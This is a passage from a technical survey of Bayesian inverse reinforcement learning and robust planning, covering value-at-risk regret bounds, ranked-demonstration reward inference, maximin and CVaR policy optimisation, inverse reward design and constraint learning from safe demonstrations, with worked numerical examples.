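where $a_t$ is the action taken in state $s_t$ and $b$ runs over all the actions available there. With a uniform prior, the reward posterior is proportional to this. The algorithm samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC): it repeatedly makes a small random change to the weights, solves the MDP for the new reward, and keeps or rejects the change depending on how the likelihood has moved. In the grid experiments, Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, dropped the first 100 and kept every twentieth, which leaves 495 rewards.

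For each sampled reward $R_i$, the algorithm computes the loss $Z_i$, the regret of $\pi$ relative to the best policy for $R_i$. The demonstrations can be partial or imperfect because $\pi$ is not compared with the demonstrator.

The last step is to sort the losses. The target is the 0.95 value at risk. With 1,000 samples the obvious estimate is the 950th smallest loss, but that is too low about half the time. The number of samples below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution with mean 950 and standard deviation 6.9. To be 95 per cent confident, the algorithm moves up by 1.645 standard deviations:

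$$k=\left\lceil N\alpha+z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}-\tfrac12\right\rceil=\lceil 950+11.3-0.5\rceil=961.$$

The bound is therefore the 961st smallest loss, though an exact binomial calculation gives the 962nd. With fewer than 59 independent samples, even the largest loss would not be a 95 per cent bound.

In the corridor example without the cost limit, $\theta$ is the advantage of the short route over the long one, and all values from −1 to 1 are equally likely at first. The robot plans to go the long way, which loses $\theta$ when $\theta$ is positive. Before the robot has seen anything, the 0.95 value at risk is 0.90. With $\beta=5$, it falls to 0.25 after the robot watches the porter go the long way once.

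### How tight the bound was

The main experiments, from 2017, used 200 random worlds on a 9-by-9 grid with eight types of terrain. Brown and Niekum compared their bound with one that Umar Syed and Robert Schapire had derived in 2008 from a Hoeffding-type inequality:

| 95 per cent confidence bound on regret | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Held in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% of worlds |
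| 0.99 value at risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. No policy in these worlds can have a regret above 10, because the best and worst terrain differ by at most 1 per step and $\gamma=0.9$. All three figures in the last row are therefore vacuous, and the bound would need about 200 demonstrations to fall below 10.

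Syed and Schapire's bound holds whatever the true reward is, whereas the value at risk allows for only 95 per cent of the posterior. The experiment also drew its true rewards from the same uniform distribution that the algorithm used as its prior, so a correct posterior would cover the truth at least 95 per cent of the time on average. The 98 per cent result is therefore good evidence that the sampler works, but weaker evidence that the bound would hold for a demonstrator whose reward is unlikely under the prior.

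On the highway task, the new bound ranks the three policies correctly, at 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44. But the first two bounds differ by only 0.24, even though the first policy had no collisions and the second, which ignores other cars, averaged 13.65. A threshold that accepted any policy with a regret bound below 1.1 would accept both.

### Preferences instead of planning

Solving an MDP for every sample is affordable on a small grid but not in a video game. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, put the price of a single sample for an Atari game at more than ten hours of training. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses ranked demonstrations. The probability that somebody prefers trajectory $j$ to trajectory $i$ is

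$$\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}+e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the sum of rewards along the trajectory. Computing this takes no planning at all.

A neural network is trained to turn screen images into 64 features, using tasks such as predicting the next frame or how far apart two frames are in time. Bayesian REX then freezes the network and assumes that the reward is linear in the features, so each demonstration reduces to one vector of feature totals. With 66 pairwise preferences, drawing 100,000 sample rewards took about five minutes on a laptop. One matrix multiplication then converts an estimate of a policy's feature expectations into its return under every sampled reward. Computing regret would require finding the best policy for each sampled reward, so Brown and colleagues instead use the 5th percentile of the policy's returns as a lower bound on its return.

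In the game Beam Rider, this helped identify a bad policy, one that does nothing. It survives until the emulator times out after about 100,000 steps, and the average sampled reward gives it a small reward for each step. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four trained policies, though its real score was 0. The 5th percentile of its predicted return was −1,557.1, compared with 31.5 for that trained policy.

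The results in Breakout were less clear. A policy that never releases the ball had a 5th percentile of 1.0, above the 0.5 of the weakest trained policy, which does score points. The policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points, about ten times the best of the other trained policies, yet its 5th percentile was −370.2. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings didn't show whether hitting the upper bricks was good. Brown and colleagues then added one ranked game from each of these two policies, which changed the 5th percentiles to −13.5 for the idle policy and 289.1 for the high-scoring one. A policy can therefore have a poor bound simply because the data contain too little information about its behavior.

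Ranked demonstrations are not always available. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a reward posterior from pixels and ordinary demonstrations without MCMC. Their network learns a Gaussian distribution over the optimal values $Q^*$, from which the Bellman equation gives the rewards in one step:

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

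An earlier scalable method, by Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar, learned a single estimate of $Q^*$, which tied its rewards to one policy and made the posterior too narrow. Any quantile of the loss computed from that posterior would be too small. Bajgar and colleagues keep the uncertainty about $Q^*$, but their posterior is an approximation, and they train it only where they have data. They recommend adding trajectories that the expert did not produce, since uncertainty matters most where the expert never went.

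### When to stop asking for demonstrations

A robot can use a bound on its regret to decide whether it has seen enough demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) divides the regret by that of a policy that acts at random. This removes the arbitrary scale of the reward, so a threshold of 0.3 means losing at most 30 per cent of what random behaviour would lose. After each demonstration, the robot computes the 95 per cent confidence bound on the 0.95 value at risk and stops asking for more once the bound is below the threshold.

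In grid and driving simulations, the rule's decisions to stop were almost always right, and it needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations than a rule that tests the policy on held-out ones. Hoeffding-type bounds would have required between 64,963 and 3.65 million demonstrations, depending on the threshold and the bound. The proportion of wrong decisions to stop stayed below 5 per cent until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

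Eleven people then taught the robot, with a threshold of 0.3. The robot stopped after seeing 22 per cent of the states in the grid task and 25 per cent in the driving task, while the two alternative rules needed 45 to 69 per cent. Participants also rated its policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Between 8 and 14 per cent of what they demonstrated was suboptimal, even when they had designed the reward themselves.

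The rule's 95 per cent confidence applies to a single calculation of the bound, so a robot that checks after each of twenty demonstrations has twenty chances to stop too early because of an unlucky set of samples. Using more samples for each check remedies this with little extra computation.

Trinh and colleagues also try a rule based on percentage improvement over a trusted baseline policy. This rule does not require knowing the best possible return, but the percentage depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. In the corridor, the obvious safe baseline is to take the long way round, which earns 0, so the percentage is undefined.

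The robot can also choose where to ask for a demonstration. If it asks at the state with the highest value at risk, it needs about 13 per cent fewer states. But *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss from a starting state may come from a bad choice much later, where a demonstration would be more useful. The paper's method instead asks where the answer should reveal most about which of the policy's actions are wrong.

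Their stopping criterion is almost the same (regret below $\varepsilon$ with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$), but they prove that the robot will reach it. As long as no policy meets the criterion, some state exists where the robot's action is seriously wrong with probability at least $\delta/|S|$. Watching a noisy expert there yields at least a minimum expected amount of information. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so the expected number of queries is at most

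$$\frac{4h\,|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2},\qquad h\le\ln 3\cdot|S||A|(|A|-1),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, $\beta=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this comes to about 1.5 trillion. In Bajgar and colleagues' experiments on grids of that size, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the criterion within 50 queries. The theorem rules out endless questioning, but for planning a budget it is useless.

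### What the confidence level covers

The confidence level $1-\delta$ accounts only for sampling error in the quantile, and only if the samples are independent. MCMC samples are correlated. If 1,000 of them carry as much information as 100 independent samples, the right choice is roughly the 986th smallest loss instead of the 961st. If the chain has missed a region of plausible rewards, no choice of rank is safe. The variational method can draw any number of independent samples, but from a distribution that only approximates the posterior.

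The likelihood matters more. In the corridor example, the porter's single trip gives a value at risk of 0.83 if $\beta=1$, 0.25 if $\beta=5$ and 0 if $\beta=50$, and the trip itself says nothing about which is right. Brown and Niekum saw the same effect when their simulated demonstrator acted at random 20 per cent of the time. For $\beta$ above 1 and up to 10 the bounds were accurate and tighter than the feature-count bound, but at 50 they often fell below the true regret. (A later section takes up other ways in which the model of the demonstrator can be wrong.)

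Data preparation can have a similar effect. Brown and Niekum delete repeated state–action pairs so that a few common ones don't dominate the likelihood. If a porter takes the short corridor on three trips out of ten, this would leave one trip of each kind and make him look indifferent.

The feature set limits the bound in a way that doesn't show up in any quantile. If the features omit collisions, no sampled reward can penalise them, but the posterior may still be narrow and the bound tight. Trinh and colleagues list shared features among their assumptions.

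*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) bounds regret without a prior. It constructs an ellipsoid that contains the true reward weights with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the randomness of the demonstrations. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the demonstrations have tested and wide elsewhere. It yields a bound on regret, including the entropy bonus, in every environment from which the learner can request demonstrations, and the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The method still needs known features, a reward linear in them and a known $\beta$. If the demonstrator departs from the assumed model, the paper adds an error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality.

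### The same procedure for a cost

Brown and Niekum note that their method can bound any function of a policy and a reward, not only regret. To check a constraint on expected cost, the robot samples cost functions $\hat c_1,\dots,\hat c_N$ from a posterior, computes the policy's expected cost under each, and sorts the results. It accepts the policy if the $k$th smallest is at most the limit $\xi$. This is easier than bounding regret because the robot doesn't have to compute optimal policies. If costs are linear in features, one matrix multiplication gives all the expected costs.

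Suppose the robot is unsure how much it disturbs patients in the short corridor, and its posterior for the cost of a trip through it is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. If the robot takes the short corridor on 30 per cent of trips, its expected cost averaged over the posterior is 0.3, which equals the limit. But the 961st smallest of 1,000 sampled costs is about 1.46, so the bound on the expected cost is 0.44, which exceeds the limit, and the policy fails. To pass, the robot can take the short corridor on at most 20.5 per cent of trips. With several limits, it can record the largest excess over any limit under each sample and take the same quantile of those values.

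A robot that searches through many policies for one that passes a safety check will tend to find one that suits its particular samples. Using fresh samples for the final check solves this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) splits the data in this way for language models. Its algorithm trains a model against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the model's expected cost, then tests it on held-out prompts. It returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the cost meets the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. With $\delta=0.1$, which allows a 10 per cent chance of returning an unsafe model, none of 30 runs returned one. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, about one in 24 sets of 30 runs would have no failures.

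Their guarantee covers the random choice of prompts and responses but assumes that one learned cost function is correct, whereas a cost posterior would represent uncertainty about that function. The limit of zero in the 30-run experiment is also a problem, because Chittepu and colleagues learn the cost only from comparisons of which response is more harmful. Adding a constant to every cost leaves those comparisons unchanged, so the data do not determine where zero lies. A cost posterior learned from comparisons therefore needs further evidence to locate zero, such as examples that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

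Other researchers have put a distribution on the constraint. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, infer constraints from ranked groups of demonstrations and, like Bayesian REX, do not compute a new policy at each step. Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a distribution for the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe, and plan with a low quantile of it. At 90 per cent confidence, there is a 0.9 probability that the true fraction is higher than the one used in planning. With few demonstrations, the constraint is strict and the policy earns little reward. If the reward is below what the user requires, the algorithm indicates that more demonstrations are needed. However, the 90 per cent applies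 to each trajectory separately. A policy that can produce thousands of trajectories may well produce some for which the estimated fraction is too high, and maximising reward favours those trajectories.

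## Choosing a policy for the worst plausible rewards

The bounds in the last section test a policy that the robot already has, but if that policy fails, the robot still has to find a better one. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) treat this search as an optimisation problem in which the agent picks the policy that earns the most under the worst reward that fits an expert's behaviour.

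### A game against the consistent rewards

Rewards are again linear in $k$ features, with weights $w$ between −1 and 1. The consistent reward set $\mathcal W$ contains every $w$ under which the expert's return comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

$$w^\top f(E)\ \ge\ w^\top f(\pi)-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

The agent then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{w\in\mathcal W}\ w^\top f(\pi).$$

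This is a game in which the agent chooses feature expectations and an adversary then picks the weights in $\mathcal W$ that minimize the agent's return. If the true weights are in $\mathcal W$, the agent's true return is at least the value of the game, because the adversary could have picked those weights. This guarantee doesn't bound regret or any separate cost.

Several experts can contribute, even if they worked in different environments, as long as they share the same weights. Each expert adds inequalities that shrink $\mathcal W$, which can raise the value of the game but never lower it.

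In Huang and colleagues' example, an expert takes the top of two routes. That route is worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while the bottom route is worth 90 under both. With $\varepsilon=25$, both rewards fit the expert's choice, since the top route is never worth more than 20 less than the bottom one. The maximin policy takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90. Apprenticeship learning, which looks for a policy at least as good as the expert's under every basic reward, would take the top route, because the bottom one is worth 10 less under the first reward.

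The exact tolerance hardly matters here. Suppose the true reward can be any weighted average of the two rewards. A tolerance $\varepsilon$ below 20 excludes the averages closest to the second reward, but under the worst remaining average, the top route is worth $90-\varepsilon$. The agent therefore leaves the expert's route for any positive $\varepsilon$, and at $\varepsilon=0$ the two routes tie.

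The limit on the size of the weights matters because losses grow with the scale of the reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a problem in which every policy has infinite worst-case regret without such a limit.

### Solving the game

$\mathcal W$ has one constraint for every policy, which is too many to write down. But we can easily check a single $w$ by solving the MDP with $w$ as the reward. If the best policy beats the expert by more than $\varepsilon$, then $w$ is inconsistent, because it violates that policy's constraint, an inequality that every consistent reward satisfies. A procedure that either accepts a point or returns such an inequality is called a separation oracle.

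The agent also needs a separation oracle for the set of feature expectations that some policy can achieve. A classical theorem of combinatorial optimisation shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for maximising any linear function over a polytope also yields a polynomial-time separation oracle for that polytope. Maximising $w^\top f$ over the achievable feature expectations is ordinary planning with reward weights $w$, so an MDP solver is enough to build the oracle.

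The game is now a linear program that maximises a number $z$ subject to $z\le w^\top f$ for every $w$ in $\mathcal W$. To check a candidate $(f,z)$, the agent first checks whether $f$ is achievable, then finds the consistent $w$ that gives $f the lowest value. If $z$ is above that value, this $w$ gives the violated inequality. The ellipsoid method can solve the program using only these checks. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solution, checks its centre, and uses the violated inequality to shrink the ellipsoid. This takes only polynomially many checks, so Huang and colleagues obtain their Theorem 1, which states that an agent with an exact polynomial-time MDP solver can compute the maximin policy exactly in polynomial time.

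The solution is a vector of feature expectations, which the agent must turn into a policy. The oracle accepts $f$ only after solving the MDP for a series of rewards, and $f$ is always a weighted average of the feature expectations of the policies found along the way. Another linear program finds the weights. The agent then draws one of these policies at random, with those weights as probabilities, and follows it throughout. Some kind of randomness can be unavoidable. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with uncertain rewards in which the best policy has to choose an action with probability 1/2, and notes that random policies are hard to explain to practitioners, for example in healthcare.

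Running one ellipsoid method inside another is slow, so Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm based on "follow the perturbed leader", a method from online learning. In each round, the agent plans for the sum of all the weights the adversary has chosen so far, plus a random perturbation. The adversary picks the consistent weights that are worst for the sum of the agent's past feature expectations, plus another perturbation. After $T$ rounds, the agent outputs an equal mixture of its $T$ policies.

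The proof of their Theorem 2 needs one fact about this method: in total, each side does at most $B$ worse than its best fixed choice in hindsight, where $B$ grows only like $\sqrt T$. Take any consistent $w$. The mixture's total return under $w$ is at least the return that the agent collected during the game, minus $B$. The collected return is in turn at least what the best fixed policy would have earned against the adversary's actual choices, minus another $B$. Those choices average to a consistent reward, because $\mathcal W$ is convex, so the best fixed policy earns at least $T$ times the value of the game. Dividing by $T$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the mixture falls short of the maximin value by at most

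$$\frac{2B}{T}=\frac{k^2\big(6+4\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}\big)}{\sqrt T}.$$

For five features, scaled so that no feature expectation exceeds 1, with 5,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, the error bound is 4.8. Returns in this case lie between −5 and 5, so the theorem allows an error of almost half the range. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 11.7 million rounds. In practice, the algorithm appeared to converge much sooner, taking 325 rounds and a little under an hour on a desktop computer for a 50-by-50 grid with 25 features.

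A version of the theorem allows for a planner with a known error $\eta$. The oracle may then accept slightly inconsistent rewards, but multiplying such a reward by $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\eta)$ makes it consistent, and the agent loses little.

### Unfamiliar terrain

In their main 2018 experiment, Huang and colleagues had an expert cross a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain. The agent then had to reach a goal in a 50-by-50 grid where a new type covered 20% of the area. They compared the maximin policy with one based on the correct rewards for the four familiar types and a random guess for the new one. Over 100 runs, the maximin policy never entered the new terrain, while the other policy sometimes crossed it. When one move in ten went in a random direction, the maximin policy kept further from the new terrain and entered it only occasionally.

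The demonstrations contain no evidence about the fifth terrain, so every weight in the allowed range is consistent with them, and the adversary picks a bad one. The agent therefore avoids that terrain because of the range the researchers chose. They also used only maps on which the agent could reach the goal under every consistent reward. On a map where all paths cross the fifth terrain, a sufficiently bad weight would mean the agent did better by never reaching the goal.

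Their second test used a cart that balances a pole on a track with a marked zone on either side. Each step in the left zone costs 2 and each step in the right zone earns 2, but the agent doesn't know this. After seeing an expert who had faced only the left zone, the agent stayed in a narrow band near the centre and avoided both zones. When it also had the policy of an expert who had faced only the right zone, it ranged further to the right. Until then its caution had cost it a bonus. (The planner here was Q-learning, with no proven limit on its error, so the theorems do not cover this test.)

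### Giving the bad case a probability

A maximin agent takes the bottom route even if the second reward has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. If the first reward has probability 0.9, the top route is worth 97 on average, 7 more than the bottom route. But in the worst tenth of cases the top route is worth only 70, which is 20 less than the bottom route.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, or BROIL, maximise a weighted mix of the two criteria:

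$$\nu\,\mathbb E[\psi(\pi,R)]+(1-\nu)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)].$$

The expectation is over the reward posterior, $\psi is for now the return, and the CVaR is the average return in the worst $1-\alpha$ of the posterior. With $\alpha=0.9$, the top route scores $70+27\nu$ and the bottom route scores 90, so the agent switches to the top route when $\nu$ exceeds $20/27$, or about 0.74. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.8 makes the first reward half of the tail, which raises the top route's CVaR to 85 and lowers the switching point to 0.42.

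Value at risk would miss the problem. There is a 90 per cent chance that the top route is worth 100, so its 0.9 value at risk is 100, however little it is worth under the other reward. Optimising a policy for a quantile is also NP-hard. CVaR avoids both difficulties, thanks to the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\max_\sigma\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb E[\max(0,\sigma-X)]\Big).$$

For the top route, set $\sigma=100$. The expected shortfall is $0.1\times30=3$, dividing by $1-\alpha=0.1$ gives 30, and the CVaR is 70.

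With $N$ equally likely samples $R_1,\dots,R_N$ from the posterior, the return under each is linear in the occupancy measure $\mu$. The shortfalls are the only part that isn't linear, and an extra variable $y_i$ for each sample takes care of them:

$$\max_{\mu,\sigma,y}\ \frac{\nu}{N}\sum_i\mu^\top R_i+(1-\nu)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_i y_i\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\ge\sigma-\mu^\top R_i,\ \ y_i\ge0,$$

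where $\mu$ must also satisfy the flow equations of an occupancy measure. This is a linear program. In tests on a laptop, it took a few hundred seconds for problems with thousands of states.

Since CVaR is never above the value at risk, a policy with a CVaR of 90 has a posterior probability of at least $\alpha$ of earning 90 or more. That CVaR comes from the samples used in planning, so, as before, a final check needs new samples.

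In one of the 2020 case studies, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Leaving an old machine alone costs little on average, but the cost distribution has a long tail. With $\nu=1$, the policy never replaced anything. With $\nu=0$ and $\alpha=0.99$, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values of $\nu$ greatly improved results in the tail and slightly worsened the average.

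The same technique can limit an uncertain cost. The CVaR of the cost is convex in the occupancy measure, so a planner can cap the CVaR at $\xi$ and still solve a linear program. In the last section's example, the cost of a trip through the short corridor was uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. The highest 5 per cent of those values average 1.475, so the robot could take the corridor on at most 20.3 per cent of trips.

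### Measuring against the demonstrator

A second version of BROIL defines $\psi$ as the policy's return minus the demonstrator's. This reverses the decision in the two-route example. The demonstrator took the top route, so that route scores 0 under both rewards. The bottom route scores −10 under the first reward and +20 under the second. Its mean is −7 and its worst tenth is −10, so the agent chooses the top route for every value of $\nu$.

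The two versions also differed in a small grid of red and white cells. The single demonstration stayed on white cells, and the agent had to plan from cells that the demonstrator never visited. With $\nu=0$, the version that compares its returns with the demonstrator's avoided all red cells. The version that uses plain returns took a shortcut through one red cell, because many posterior samples penalized white cells too, and a longer path crosses more of them. Which version is "safer" depends on whether red cells or long paths are the real danger. Brown, Niekum and Petrik write that their algorithm "does not guarantee safety", and that a policy robust to the agent's uncertainty may not match what a person would call safe.

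Linear programs need a known environment with a manageable number of states. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace the program by gradient steps on the policy (PG-BROIL). The agent collects trajectories, estimates its return $v_i$ under each sampled reward $R_i$, and finds the best threshold $\sigma^*$ by trying each $v_i$. In the next step, reward $R_i$ counts in proportion to its probability times

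$$\nu+\frac{1-\nu}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf 1[v_i\le\sigma^*].$$

With $\nu=0$ and $\alpha=0.95$, a reward in the tail counts twenty times its probability and all the others count for nothing.

Javed and colleagues first tested this on a simulated robot that could reach its goal by crossing a grey area. Crossing was worth 5 on average, but carried a 5 per cent chance of a penalty of 500. For high $\nu$ the robot went straight through the area, and for low $\nu$ it went almost all the way round. At $\nu=0$ training became unstable, and the resulting policy was worse than the one for $\nu=0.2$ on both the mean and the tail. They suspect the instability comes from the indicator in the formula above, which makes a reward's influence jump as it enters or leaves the tail.

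In another task, a robot had to collect litter without entering a grey border, and learned from only three comparisons between demonstrations. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 3.4 for the best of five other methods, and spent 0.1 steps in the grey area, compared with 1.2. A method that estimated a single reward learned a small bonus for being in the white area, and its policy mostly stayed there. The bonus was negative in many posterior samples, so a policy that relied on it would have done badly under the worst of those samples. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, compared with 1.7 for the best alternative.

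These figures are for the best value of $\nu$, which was 0.8 for litter and 0.3 for Boxing. A user who doesn't know the true reward cannot choose $\nu$ in this way. The policy-gradient version also no longer guarantees that the planner has found the best policy for its samples.

### A written reward as evidence

The set of plausible rewards need not come from demonstrations. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a designer writes a reward function with a particular training environment in mind, and the robot treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. The assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If $\tilde w$ is the written reward and $\tilde f$ the feature expectations of the behaviour it produces there,

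$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\ \propto\ \exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde f).$$

Inverting this with Bayes' rule gives a posterior over the true weights $w$. The normalising constant is hard to compute because it covers every reward that the designer could have written and requires planning for each. One approximation is to act as if the robot had seen $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces, and run ordinary IRL on them.

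If the training environment contains grass and dirt but no lava, the weight on lava has no effect on behaviour there, so the posterior for that weight stays as wide as the prior, whatever reward the designer wrote. A robot that plans for the worst posterior sample goes round the lava. In the 2017 experiments, lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps, and this method entered it far less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors' readings had always matched in training but differed on lava. It did less well when the reward was defined on the output of a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava and could mistake it for the target.

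Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot like this also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, and suggest that it ask the designer about them.

They compared an adversary that chooses one reward for a whole trajectory, as in Huang and colleagues' game, with one that chooses a new reward at every step. Suppose that a route passes two wards, and the robot knows that exactly one of them is occupied but not which. The worst single reward penalizes the route for one disturbance, while a step-by-step adversary penalizes it for two. Yet the step-by-step version worked much better in their tests. They think this is because they had few samples. The step-by-step adversary needs only one sample that makes lava bad, whereas the other needs a single sample that makes every doubtful type of terrain bad at once. If so, better sampling would remove most of the step-by-step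 version's advantage. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead restricts the adversary to rewards that correlate with a given proxy. This links the rewards of different states, so the adversary cannot push all of them to their worst values together, but the planner then has to solve the max-min problem directly.

### Where to put zero

Adding 50 to every policy's return under one of the plausible rewards does not change which policy has the highest mean return, but it can change which policy is best in the worst case, because that reward may no longer give the lowest return. This is why subtracting the expert's return made BROIL choose the top route again. Behaviour gives no evidence about such constants, so someone has to choose a reference point and give it the same value under every reward.

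Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed the problem and tried several reference points. If the starting state is worth zero under every reward, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average behaviour in training is worth zero, the robot falls back on similar behaviour. The second choice worked best, probably because their test maps resembled the training maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

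Another option is to use regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best one for the same reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose minimising the worst-case loss over the consistent set. The loss depends on the task, and for planning it is the regret. In the two-route example, always taking the top route risks a regret of 20, and always taking the bottom route risks 10. Taking the top route a third of the time lowers the worst-case regret to 6.7. Lazzati and Metelli call the lowest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. If it is too high, no policy will help, and the agent needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

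The choice of zero also affects recent work on efficiency. Sets of plausible rewards usually contain many that differ only by potential shaping, and an adversary that searches by noisy gradient steps wastes steps moving between them. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep one reward from each such group and prove that every policy's worst-case return stays the same. The proof relies on a convention that the potential is zero at the starting state. Otherwise, shaping would shift all returns by an amount that can differ from one reward to another, with the consequences just described. In their experiments, none of which had a cost limit, the method raised the return of a simulated runner from 1,583 to 3,288 and returns in the other seven environments by 9 to 38 per cent.

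They also show that for some sets of rewards, the worst-case return equals the ordinary return plus an entropy bonus, minus a constant. An agent that plans with such a bonus is therefore planning for the worst reward in such a set.

### The corridor again

The tie behind Lindner and colleagues' Proposition 1 also prevents maximin from guaranteeing safety. Every reward that makes the porter's behaviour exactly optimal gives both routes the same value, so all policies have the same worst case. Always taking the short corridor is therefore a maximin policy, even though it breaks the limit by 0.7.

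A positive tolerance breaks the tie, but the reference point then decides the outcome. Let $\varepsilon=0.21$, so that the short corridor may be worth up to 0.3 more than the long way or up to 0.7 less:

| What counts as zero | Worst-case score when the robot goes short with probability $p$ | Chosen $p$ | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing fixed, each route worth between −1 and 1 | −1 | Any | Up to 0.7 |
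| The long way round | $-0.7p$ | 0 | 0 |
| The short corridor | $-0.3(1-p)$ | 1 | 0.7 |
| The porter's own return | $-0.7(p-0.3)$ above 0.3, $-0.3(0.3-p)$ below | 0.3 | 0 |
| The best return under each reward (regret) | $-\max\{0.7p,\ 0.3(1-p)\}$ | 0.3 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the robot is safe only because it reproduces the porter's behaviour. In the second row, it is safe because somebody chose the harmless route as the reference. Planning for the worst reward works well against things demonstrators never touched, such as new terrain, but much less well against things they did in moderation, because their behaviour is evidence that those things were worth doing.

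If the designer knows the cost function and the limit, there is a worst-case problem that does protect the limit. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, show that a constrained problem can be written as a game in which the adversary chooses the price of cost:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{0\le\lambda\le\Lambda}\ J_r(\pi)+\lambda\,(\xi-J_c(\pi)).$$

The adversary's best choice is equivalent to the one-sided penalty described earlier, with $\Lambda$ as the penalty per unit of cost above the limit. The term $\lambda\xi$ sets the zero point at the limit. With $\lambda$ allowed to range up to 2, the robot in the corridor example takes the short corridor on 30 per cent of trips, but without this term it would always go the long way. IRL cannot infer the term from behaviour, because it is the same for every policy and so does not affect which policy the demonstrator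 prefers.

Their Proposition 2 requires only that the range of multipliers include an optimal one, $\lambda^*$. That makes the value of the game equal to the best safe return, but it doesn't rule out unsafe solutions. In the corridor, always going short again ties with the best safe policy when $\Lambda=\lambda^*=1$. With $\Lambda=2$, always going short scores −0.4, compared with 0.3 for the best safe policy. Their convergence theorem for this kind of game also assumes that the objective is strongly concave in the adversary's choice, whereas this one is linear in $\lambda$. In a test on a small language model, the objective levelled off during training, which is evidence of convergence but not of compliance with the limit.

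When the task reward is also uncertain, $\Lambda$ has to exceed the highest constraint multiplier that any plausible reward implies. If the short corridor might be worth as much as 3, a maximum multiplier of 2 is too low, because a robot that always takes the short corridor would score $3-1.4=1.6$, compared with 0.9 for the best safe policy.

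## Staying within mixtures of demonstrated safe behaviour

A robot that copies a safe porter stays within the limit whatever the porter's reward was. Lindner and colleagues build on this in Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), their alternative to IRL for problems with constraints. CoCoRL uses demonstrations from several people who have different goals but obey the same limits. It identifies the policies that must be safe if all the demonstrations are safe, without inferring the demonstrators' rewards or the true cost function. The robot can then choose the best of those policies for any reward.

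### Why mixtures are safe

Suppose that there are $n$ costs, each linear in known features, so that $J_{c_j}(\pi)=u_j^\top f(\pi)$ for some unknown weights $u_j$. The limits $\xi_j$ are also unknown. Let $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ be safe demonstrated policies, and let $\pi$ be any policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs, with nonnegative weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1. Then for every cost,

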